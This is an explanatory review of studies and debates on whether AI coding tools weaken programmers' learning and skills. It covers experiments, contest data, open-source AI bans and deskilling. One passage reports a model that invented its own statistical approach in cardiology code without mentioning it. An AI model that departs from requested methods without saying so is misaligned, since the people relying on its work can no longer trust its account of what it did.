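Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task if AI does it for them. He defends using AI because companies pay engineers to deliver working software, and people who work faster get more tasks to learn from. If they learned 75% as much from each task, they would need a third more tasks to learn the same amount. The quiz averages, 50% with AI and 67% without, are in about that ratio, but the AI group was only about 8% quicker. Part of each score also probably came from what people already knew. If a Python programmer who had never seen Trio could get 30% on the quiz, the AI group gained 20 points from the task and the others 37, so the AI group would need nearly twice as many tasks to catch up. Goedecke suspects that there is no real substitute for working through a codebase by hand. He suggests that engineers may one day have to spend a fifth of their time studying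 their own code, as doctors take courses to keep up.

He also complains that GPT-4o was out of date. It was, but it could already write correct code for both tasks, so a better model would have mattered less than on harder work. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents, because some participants seemed to think hard about the tasks while deciding what to ask. Nobody in their experiment used an agent, so this is a guess.

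sicpers.info's *Opinionated Read* has a better objection, which is that people took the quiz minutes after the tasks. A quiz a week later might have shown a larger difference, or none. The same critic argues that the less experienced programmers became much faster with AI at no cost to their learning, but only four of the participants had coded for three years or less, two in each half.

### What students remembered two days later

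Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, did give a delayed test. Their participants were computing students who were taking, or had recently finished, their first course. The students had 30 minutes to solve three short problems in C, each harder than the last. About half used ChatGPT, and the rest used Google with its AI features switched off. Afterwards they answered ten questions about the problems without seeing their code, and they answered the same questions again 48 hours later. These are the results for the 55 students in the analysis:

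| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the problems | 16.4 min | 24.1 min |
| Score for the submitted code | 89% | 69% |
| Quiz straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Quiz 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |
| Accurately recalled a line of their code straight afterwards | 48% | 85% |
| Accurately recalled a line 48 hours later | 45% | 65% |

After two days, 12 of the 29 ChatGPT users could not recall any line they had submitted, compared with one of the 26 people in the other group. The two groups forgot at about the same rate over that time, so the ChatGPT users had mostly failed to learn the material in the first place. A teacher who marked only the code would have thought they had learned more than the other group.

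However, 15 of the ChatGPT users had pasted in the problem and accepted the answer, while the other 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT to check it. Some quiz questions were about details of the submitted solutions, so the quiz partly measured who had written the code, and a student could do badly and still understand C. The ChatGPT group also spent almost eight minutes less on the problems, and Bergh and Vassar could not separate the effect of less time from the effect of less thought. Per minute of work, the ChatGPT users scored slightly higher on the quiz, which gives some support to Goedecke's argument about volume. In an earlier experiment that Bergh and Vassar describe, AI made no significant difference to what beginners learning Python retained, either immediately or a week later.

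Using AI well is also harder than it sounds. One student asked ChatGPT to act as a tutor and give only questions and hints, but the conversation kept returning to the same points and the student ran out of time on the second problem. Two students without AI used Google as if it were a chatbot, and they didn't reach the third problem either.

Neither Bergh and Vassar nor Shen and Tamkin asked people to write a new program without help. Their results are about understanding and memory, so readers can only infer from them whether people can still code by hand.

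### Experiments in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students learned more with AI. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use any AI they liked. On a test straight afterwards, without AI, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%, an effect size of 0.28 (Fan gives 0.27). A week later the lead had shrunk to 3.9 points, an effect size of 0.21, which is on the edge of statistical significance.

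The first figure may be a little too high, because the students who were allowed AI were also more likely to admit breaking the rules, for example by using outside help during the test. Excluding the students who admitted this lowers the effect to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

Contractor and Reyes also read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. Of those who used it, 61% worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and 9% had it do the work for them. The 9% handed in much better essays than the students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later, when everyone wrote another essay without AI. This fits Shen and Tamkin's patterns, although the 9% were only six or seven students.

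Other experiments have found gains. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 earlier studies and got an average effect of 0.19 on learning. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 on exams that students mostly took on paper under supervision, after their teachers designed AI tools for the course. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59.

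The design of an AI tool can greatly affect how much pupils learn. Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with about 1,000 pupils, which Fan considers among the strongest evidence. Access to an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot raised scores on maths practice by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss in the exam. The reviews of calculators in schools found no loss like the ordinary chatbot's, but a pupil using a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, and a chatbot can make that decision for them.

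Instructions and incentives may be one reason the Middlebury students gained when Shen and Tamkin's programmers lost. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and gave them a lottery ticket for every correct answer on the tests. Shen and Tamkin paid everyone a flat $150 and told them to work as fast as they could. A programmer with a deadline is probably closer to the situation of Shen and Tamkin's participants.

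The Middlebury students also had no reason to finish early, and most used the full 35 minutes. Those with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and looking things up. This would explain why they did better than Bergh and Vassar's students, who stopped when their code was done, but not why they did better than Shen and Tamkin's programmers, whose two groups took about the same time. The subject may matter more in that comparison, because a student can learn facts about carbon capture from a clear explanation, while learning to debug seems to require some practice at being stuck.

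### Ten thousand contest programmers

The programming experiments lasted about an hour. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 people for eight years on Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on puzzles and enter timed contests. Contest results raise or lower their ratings, as in chess.

Yao could see when people submitted code and whether it passed, but not who or what had written it. So he combined three habits that AI use might produce into a single score: solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts for each solved problem, and making fewer corrections within half an hour of a failure. Someone who codes by hand typically submits a program, learns that it fails, fixes it and submits it again. Code from an AI often passes the first time, and if it doesn't, the person may be slow to fix a program they did not write.

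Most of the users had no record of reaching the finals of two elite competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Among these users, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller in the years after ChatGPT appeared, a modest difference of about 6% of the average gain. Among the finalists, the difference was about four points and could well have been zero.

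More surprisingly, among ICPC finalists whose first rated contest was in mid-2021 or later, those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI-like habits tended to be on teams that solved more problems. This finding is based on 80 results from 67 people and is statistically borderline.

Yao's explanation is that two people can have the same practice record for different reasons. One tries a problem, asks an AI to explain the method and then practises it. The other pastes in an answer. Contestants compete in a supervised room without their own devices or outside help, and the qualifying rounds have similar rules, so the second person is unlikely to get through. Most AI users who do get through are those who learn from it. Yao can't tell whether the competitions only select such people or also give ambitious programmers a reason to practise properly.

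The evidence for this explanation has several weak points. The habits did not change sharply when GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT came out. The difference between newer and older users was largest on fairly hard problems, where AI was least likely to give a correct first answer. Someone who always picks easy problems would also pass more often at the first attempt and improve less, even without AI. But in that case the link should also appear among people who joined before 2019, and Yao found almost none there. Codeforces banned AI from its contests in September 2024 but can't enforce the ban, so ratings may reflect some help from AI. More finalists than other users had become too inactive to count, and when Yao relaxed the rule for inclusion, AI-like practice was associated with smaller gains among finalists too. He describes the contrast between the two groups as "suggestive and attrition-bounded".

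He also calls these results "erosion," but defines the word as skill that fails to form. Even eight years of records provide little evidence about whether people lost skills they once had.

### Who does the thinking

Fan distinguishes the condition an experimenter assigns, such as a chatbot that gives answers or one that gives hints, from how the person and the chatbot then divide the thinking, which the experimenter can't assign. Discussions of these experiments often confuse the two. Everyone in Shen and Tamkin's AI group had the same assistant, but one person might have used it to explain a concept while another had it write the whole program. A pupil can click through a tutor's hints without thinking, and a programmer with an unrestricted chatbot may check every line.

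Fan counts three of the studies as randomly varying the kind of help people got, and none as randomly varying how the thinking was divided between person and AI. The belief that people learn as long as they do the thinking themselves therefore rests largely on comparing people who chose to do more of the thinking with people who chose to do less. Shen and Tamkin, Contractor and Reyes, and Wu and colleagues all found this pattern through such comparisons. Their agreement is encouraging, but in each case the people who chose to think might have learned more anyway.

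Nobody yet knows whether AI is making programmers or students as a whole more or less skilled. The companies that run chatbots have records of millions of conversations, but they don't know what their users can do without the chatbot. Researchers who test people without it have rarely had more than about a thousand participants, mostly students, in one setting. Two of the sources in Fan's review, one from Codeforces and one from an online learning platform, have both large numbers of users and some measure of learning, because those websites test their users. After ChatGPT's release, students on the learning platform spent less time on problems that AI could answer. Their scores then rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones. Neither website's users are typical of people who use a general chatbot.

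Fan proposes to fill the gap by asking students for permission to link their AI conversations to tests they later take without AI. The effects of everyday use may be only 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, much smaller than those found in many experiments, so such a study would need thousands of people.

### From writing code to checking it

Professional programmers are already doing different work. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed software engineers who used AI assistants in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. Most participants (82%) said they spent less time writing code. They also reported spending less time on most other development tasks, and the balance shifted somewhat from creating things to verifying them. Vella and Blincoe propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for telling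 the AI what to do, judging its output and correcting it. The engineers felt more productive throughout, but their experience of the work got worse, especially in concentration and mental effort.

The agents that engineers use now do far more of the work than the assistants of early 2025, so the shift has probably gone further. The survey included only people who were using AI at the time, so it missed anyone who had tried it and given up. It also relied on impressions, which can be badly wrong. In a METR trial that Contractor and Reyes cite, experienced programmers using early-2025 tools believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower.

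Supervising an AI includes correcting its code, which depends on debugging, the skill on which Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap. That is a reason to worry about people who learn with AI from the start. For engineers who learned to debug long ago, the question is whether supervising an AI maintains the skill.

None of the studies described here measured whether experienced programmers had lost a skill. Shen and Tamkin's participants were mostly experienced, but Trio was new to them. Vella and Blincoe asked engineers about the effects on their skills, but their paper doesn't report the answers. The claim that senior engineers are getting rusty rests on what engineers say about themselves and on comparisons with people in other jobs, such as the Polish doctors who found fewer growths without AI. Engineers may well be right about themselves. Shen and Tamkin's participants who used AI correctly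 rated their own learning lower, and some said they had been lazy. But Contractor and Reyes's students who had worked without AI thought it would have raised their scores a week later by about 25 points, when the real effect was about four.

A proper test would give engineers unfamiliar bugs to fix without AI, let them work as usual for six months, and then give them similar bugs. It would also need a comparison group that kept writing code by hand, which may be hard to find. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, in a session of about an hour.

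Evidence from other jobs suggests that programmers may not lose their skills when AI writes the code. Yao describes a three-month experiment in which patent lawyers used an AI to draft documents. In a later task without it, the senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had never had the AI, while the junior ones did no better on average. At a call centre where an AI suggested replies, staff still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before the AI was introduced. Coding agents have outages too, so a software company with good records could make the same comparison.

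## Who will go on writing code by hand

Managers at large technology companies now tell their engineers to use AI, so writing code by hand is increasingly a deliberate choice. Some open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use and improve, require all contributors to write code by hand.

### Projects that refuse AI-written code

Zig, a programming language that a small foundation develops with the help of volunteers, has one of the strictest bans on language models. Its *Code of Conduct* prohibits "LLM-generated content, whether it be code or prose". Contributors also may not use a language model to find bugs, correct their spelling or translate their messages. People who don't write English can post in their own language, and readers can translate the posts themselves.

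In *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, Loris Cro (2026) says the reason for the ban is mainly about people. A project's maintainers, who decide what goes into it, could often make a change themselves in less time than it takes to coach a newcomer through it. Zig's maintainers coach newcomers anyway, because a few of them stay for years and contribute far more work than the coaching took. Frank Denis, for example, has contributed a great deal to Zig's cryptography. Cro compares this to poker, where people say you play the person, not the cards.

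A newcomer who passes on a model's answers is unlikely to be worth a maintainer's time. Some AI submissions to Zig did not even compile, and some first-time contributors sent 10,000 lines at once. Others denied using a model, then answered a maintainer's questions about their code with the model's mistakes. Cro accepts that a good contributor could use AI, but Zig already gets more contributions than it can review, so it prefers people who don't pose that risk. Critics object that nobody can reliably tell whether AI wrote a piece of code, but Cro thinks this misses the point because the maintainers are choosing which people to invest in.

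Zig may lose some useful work because of the ban. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that the developers of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, changed the Zig compiler for their own use and did not submit the change to Zig. A core Zig contributor replied that the project would have rejected it anyway because it affected the language itself.

Copyright was the first concern in some older bans. The council of Gentoo, a version of Linux, voted in April 2024 to forbid contributions made with AI's help. Gentoo's *Project:Council/AI policy* (2024) warns of copyright violations, poor quality, and ethical problems such as the industry's use of energy and water. A month later the operating system NetBSD adopted a rule that AI-generated code is "presumed to be tainted" and that nobody may add it without written approval from the core team (*Adds the current policy on LLM generated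 code to the website*, 2024).

Reasons like these can weaken as the tools improve and the law becomes clearer. QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, also had a ban on AI code. In May, Paolo Bonzini proposed relaxing it in *docs/devel* (2026), arguing that projects accepting AI code had not run into serious legal trouble. His draft would allow AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Core code would need a maintainer's prior agreement, because other code depends on it and removing it years later would be hard. Another developer, Peter Maydell, was least happy about allowing AI for documentation. He argued that documentation should record what people meant the program to do, which is lost when a model writes it from the code.

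Bans on AI-written code are still unusual. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examined the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub and 36 other well-known projects and organisations, and found 281 policies on AI. Of these, 42 (14.9%) forbid AI-written code, and 83.3% allow or encourage it. Most projects have no written policy, so the bans cover only about 2% of the projects and organisations examined. But two thirds of the policies require a lot of human involvement, such as reviewing, understanding and testing the code. More policies ban AI from comments and discussions (27.8%) than from code.

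The trend is unclear. In an earlier, smaller sample by the same researchers, 78% of policies were permissive, so the share may be rising. But the game engine Godot banned AI-generated code from contributions in the summer of 2026, according to *Godot und KI-Code* (Seyfferth, 2026). Members of Codeberg, a non-profit alternative to GitHub, went further in July, voting 358 to 144 to prohibit "vibe-coded" projects, according to *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026). Vibe coding usually means letting an AI write the code and judging it by whether it runs, without reading it.

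A rule against AI contributions does not prove that a project's own developers write code by hand. The search engine Meilisearch now refuses AI-generated content in external contributions, according to a list kept by Open Source Says No, but that wording doesn't cover its staff. The maintainers of OkHttp, a widely used networking library, do say that they don't use AI tools in their own code.

RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, a survey of 86 organisations, found that complete bans on generative AI are concentrated in low-level system projects, where reviewers have the least time. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), a study of 67 projects, points out that making code easier to generate does not make it easier to review. Many of these projects are therefore protecting their reviewers rather than the craft of writing code by hand, and they might relax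 their rules if reviewing became easy.

### Contests, courses and code that has to be right

Programming contests have a simpler reason to keep code hand-written, since they exist to find out what people can do. Organisers can enforce a ban on AI in a supervised room, as at the ICPC finals, but online they depend largely on honesty. Advent of Code, a popular set of programming puzzles that Eric Wastl publishes each December, asks people not to use AI to solve them. Its website compares using AI to sending a friend to the gym on your behalf.

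Teachers disagree about how much AI use to prohibit. In 2023 Harvard's introductory course CS50 barred students from using ChatGPT and Copilot on their assignments, and gave them its own chatbot, meant to guide them towards an answer. Mawhorter (2025), in *Why the Computer Science Curriculum Shouldn't Include Vibe Coding*, argues against teaching the practice at all. Peter Bloem, in *AI coding without the vibes*, thinks that telling students to pretend AI doesn't exist would be like telling students in the 1970s to ignore calculators. But he warns that students who hand everything to AI never learn to judge whether they have understood something, and may believe they have mastered a subject until somebody asks the right question.

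Mary Shaw, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, wants to change what courses teach. She told IBM that people need to learn "to read code written by somebody or something else". Her proposal assumes that students can learn to read code well while writing less of it, which nobody has properly tested.

Some developers still insist on writing all the code themselves where errors have serious consequences. SQLite, a small database found in most phones, "does not accept agentic code", as Willison noted when the project published the rule. It also accepts almost no code from outsiders. Its developers may read a well-written contribution as a demonstration, but they write their own version of the change.

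Rules for critical software tend to be stricter about how code is checked than about who writes it. DO-178C, the standard for software on airliners, allows engineers to generate code automatically, but they must check the output unless the generator has passed a demanding qualification. An engineer could therefore have an AI draft the code and still satisfy the standard, as long as people or qualified tools did all the checks.

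In Communications of the ACM, Siddhartha Rai predicts that a minority of programmers will go on writing and testing most of their code by hand. He expects them to work where software meets hardware and in new kinds of work, because both involve trial and error that is hard to describe to a model, though he expects even these fields to gradually use more AI. Coding agents can now run and test their own programs, so trial and error is already a weaker reason to write code by hand than it was.

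### Grief and relief

Many programmers would go on writing code simply because they like it. Gergely Orosz, a former Uber engineer who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, says in *The grief when AI writes most of the code* that he expects AI to write most of the code he releases from now on, because it works faster than he does with similar results. But it felt as if someone were taking away something valuable that he had spent years acquiring. Some of his best memories of building software are of concentrating on a hard problem, running the code and seeing it work. He wonders whether directing agents will be as satisfying.

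Others call this feeling "Deep Blue", after the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *Deep Blue*, Willison (2026) says he first felt it in early 2023. He had planned years of work on tools to help journalists clean up data. Then he gave ChatGPT a file of San Francisco police reports, and it did every clean-up task on his list with a couple of prompts. He takes comfort from chess and Go players, who went through the same thing and have "come out stronger".

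Chess may be a better guide to programming as a hobby than as a job. People still pay to watch the best human players, and tournaments forbid computer help, so a player can earn a living despite being weaker than a computer. But few customers care whether a person typed the code in their banking app. Dash (2026) distinguishes programmers who took up the work as a stable job from those who started as children and still code at night and on weekends. He expects layoffs to devastate the first group. The second group, like the demoscene's assembly programmers, has a reason to continue even if nobody pays them.

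Jarett Malouf's essay *Stack Underflow* (*The New Atlantis*, 2026) gives one of the most specific accounts of losing the ability to write code by hand. Malouf has been coding for more than a decade and works at a big technology company, where an agent now does much of the work. Malouf took a coding test, half for fun, and understood the problem well enough to teach the solution but could not write it, concluding that "suddenly I can't build a tree in Java".

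A tree is a standard way of storing data. In the most familiar kind, every number has a left and a right branch, and smaller numbers go to the left. Adding a number takes a few lines of Java:

```
Node insert(Node n, int value) {
    if (n == null) return new Node(value);
    if (value < n.value) n.left = insert(n.left, value);
    else                 n.right = insert(n.right, value);
    return n;
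}
```

Someone who remembers the idea but is out of practice could easily leave out `n.left =` on the third line. The Java program would still compile, but any number that belonged on a left branch would be lost without an error message. Agents have been trained on thousands of textbook trees and rarely get them wrong. But a reviewer has to notice similar slips in code that no textbook contains, and it is unclear whether someone who could no longer write the function would still notice the omission.

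Malouf also claims that engineers with a decade or more of experience are the least likely to lose their skills, which is odd because Malouf has that much experience and failed the test. Perhaps the claim and the test concern different skills, since Malouf still understood how to design systems. One failed test with no earlier score for comparison is weak evidence either way.

Some people have gone back to writing code by hand. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport printed letters from a senior engineer in Silicon Valley who said in January that Claude Code had cut a week's work to two days. Months later he reported that features written this way had crashed his company's product twice, and that his boss had threatened to fire him if it happened again. He now writes most of his code himself, because he thinks that is the only way to understand it properly, and uses AI for tests and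 throwaway scripts.

In an account published by Boston University, a statistician who has worked on more than thirty cardiology studies describes feeling grief at seeing AI do the coding. The grief disappeared when the statistician read the code line by line and found that the model had misapplied established methods and, after a web search, invented its own approach without mentioning it. This relief may not last, since a better model could make fewer such errors.

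Many people feel no grief. One of Newport's readers was having a lot of fun, and said that agents had built new projects that were running fine, some of them earning money. Another, who had never learned to program, now has the timer app he had long wanted. People who write to a blogger about AI are not a representative sample. Several of the happiest were also starting new projects, while some of the unhappiest were changing old, complicated ones.

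### Where the next experts would come from

Most expert programmers began by fixing small bugs and writing routine code while someone more experienced corrected them. Agents are now good at that work, so employers have less reason to hire people to do it.

There is some evidence that companies are hiring fewer young developers. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In the paper, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, they describe a gap for young workers, not a general loss of jobs. In a 2025 paper, they found nearly 20% fewer software developers of that age than at the peak in late 2022. That peak came at the end of a hiring boom, and interest rates were rising, so companies also had other reasons to cut back.

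Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) reports that hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a common cause, such as a weak job market. The two findings may both be right, because the countries differ and a general slump can hide a smaller effect of AI. The cause matters for the future supply of experts, since hiring usually recovers after a slump but may not if agents keep doing the work.

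Juniors who do find jobs may learn less in them. In *Tonje (22) sitt dilemma*, Eliassen (2026) interviewed Tonje Halse, a Norwegian developer and master's student who is torn between working at AI speed and slowing down to learn. A junior engineer who wrote to Newport had impressed colleagues by building prototypes quickly with AI, but was struggling to get a better job elsewhere. The engineer called the problem "never-skilling", meaning that the skill never forms in the first place.

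Each employer wants to hire experienced engineers, but training them is expensive and a trained engineer can leave for a competitor. An agent that does a junior's tasks makes the training look even more expensive. Volunteer projects have a stronger reason to train newcomers, because they depend on people who stay. LLVM reserves its easiest tasks, labeled "good first issue", for people working without AI, according to the machine-written news site Machine Herald (2026). Zig's coaching and FFmpeg's assembly lessons serve a similar purpose. But Cro admits that good contributions to Zig sometimes wait a long time for a review, so such projects can replace only a little of the training employers used to provide.

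In *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling*, Newport fears that programming jobs will get worse. He applies Braverman's argument about deskilling to a demonstration by Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who runs five agents at once. Newport expects managing agents to require much less skill than writing good code, which would mean fewer and worse-paid jobs. One reader replied that people who can write rigorous specifications and run many agents well will be in great demand. If Newport is right, fewer people will want to learn to write good code, though employers will still pay for some of that skill if the reader is right.

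### How many experts are enough

People who think a small minority will be enough point to assembly language, where a few specialists still support an enormous industry. Rai predicts a similar pattern for hand-written code.

A small minority of experts would be enough only if most AI-written code needed no expert to read it. Millions of programmers can share one compiler, but each company has to review its own AI-written code. Suppose that agents make 5,000 changes a week at a company and a person can carefully review 100. The company needs 50 reviewers. If the agents produce eight times as much code, it needs 400, while the team that maintains its compiler can stay the same size. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) cites records from software teams in which the time spent on code review has already risen by 441%.

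In *Agentic Coding is a Trap* (spring 2026), the developer Lars Faye argues that people need coding skill to supervise agents, and that relying on agents wears this skill away. MPT Solutions' *Agentic Coding Isn't the Trap. Supervising From Your Head Is* (2026) at first described his remedy as typing code by hand. Faye objected that he recommends regular breaks from AI tools, which is closer to what pilots do when they switch off the autopilot on an ordinary flight. MPT Solutions recommends storing more of the knowledge outside people's heads, in tests, automatic checks and logs of past mistakes. That would help with mistakes somebody has already made, but less with new ones.

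Shen and Tamkin's debugging results support Faye in part. One of Newport's readers gives a more direct example. A former engineering manager who had returned to programming let AI fix a difficult bug and spent several days reviewing the code, which then passed a strict review by colleagues. A week later the engineer could barely explain the fix to a manager, and went back to coding by hand. This suggests that a programmer can review code carefully enough to approve it and still not understand it. But the engineer was out of practice and new to that part of the program, and might also have struggled to explain a colleague's fix.

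Swift (2026), replying to Faye in *On Agentic Tools and Lock-in*, doubts that anyone knows exactly how necessary the struggle of writing code is. He guesses that it is somewhat necessary, and compares it to still teaching his children arithmetic. But schoolchildren with calculators still have arithmetic lessons, and few working programmers have anything similar.

A third group thinks the argument will soon be pointless because AI will review code better than people do. The review by Michels and colleagues describes early signs of this in a talk by Daniel Stenberg, who created the data-transfer tool curl. Worthless AI-generated bug reports had forced him to stop paying rewards for finding security bugs in curl, but skilled people using AI had also found deep flaws that no earlier tool had caught. Malouf, despite the failed test, thinks AI code will probably improve fast enough to make the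 loss of skill unimportant.

The same review found that AI was reliable at writing code but weak at detecting faults, though its studies tested older models. The model's own quality control had also missed the statistician's errors. A second model may catch more, unless it misreads the request in the same way. Ewerlöf (2026) argues in *Coding is NOT solved* that people cannot take ownership of a program without understanding it themselves. He thinks someone needs to read the code for everything except prototypes, software for personal use and cyberattacks.

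Companies could test much of this by planting known bugs in AI-written changes and counting how many each reviewer finds. They could compare AI reviewers, engineers who write code every week, and engineers who stopped a year ago. If the engineers who stopped did as well as those who still write code, Faye would have less to worry about. If the AI found nearly everything that either group found, a small minority of experts might be enough after all.
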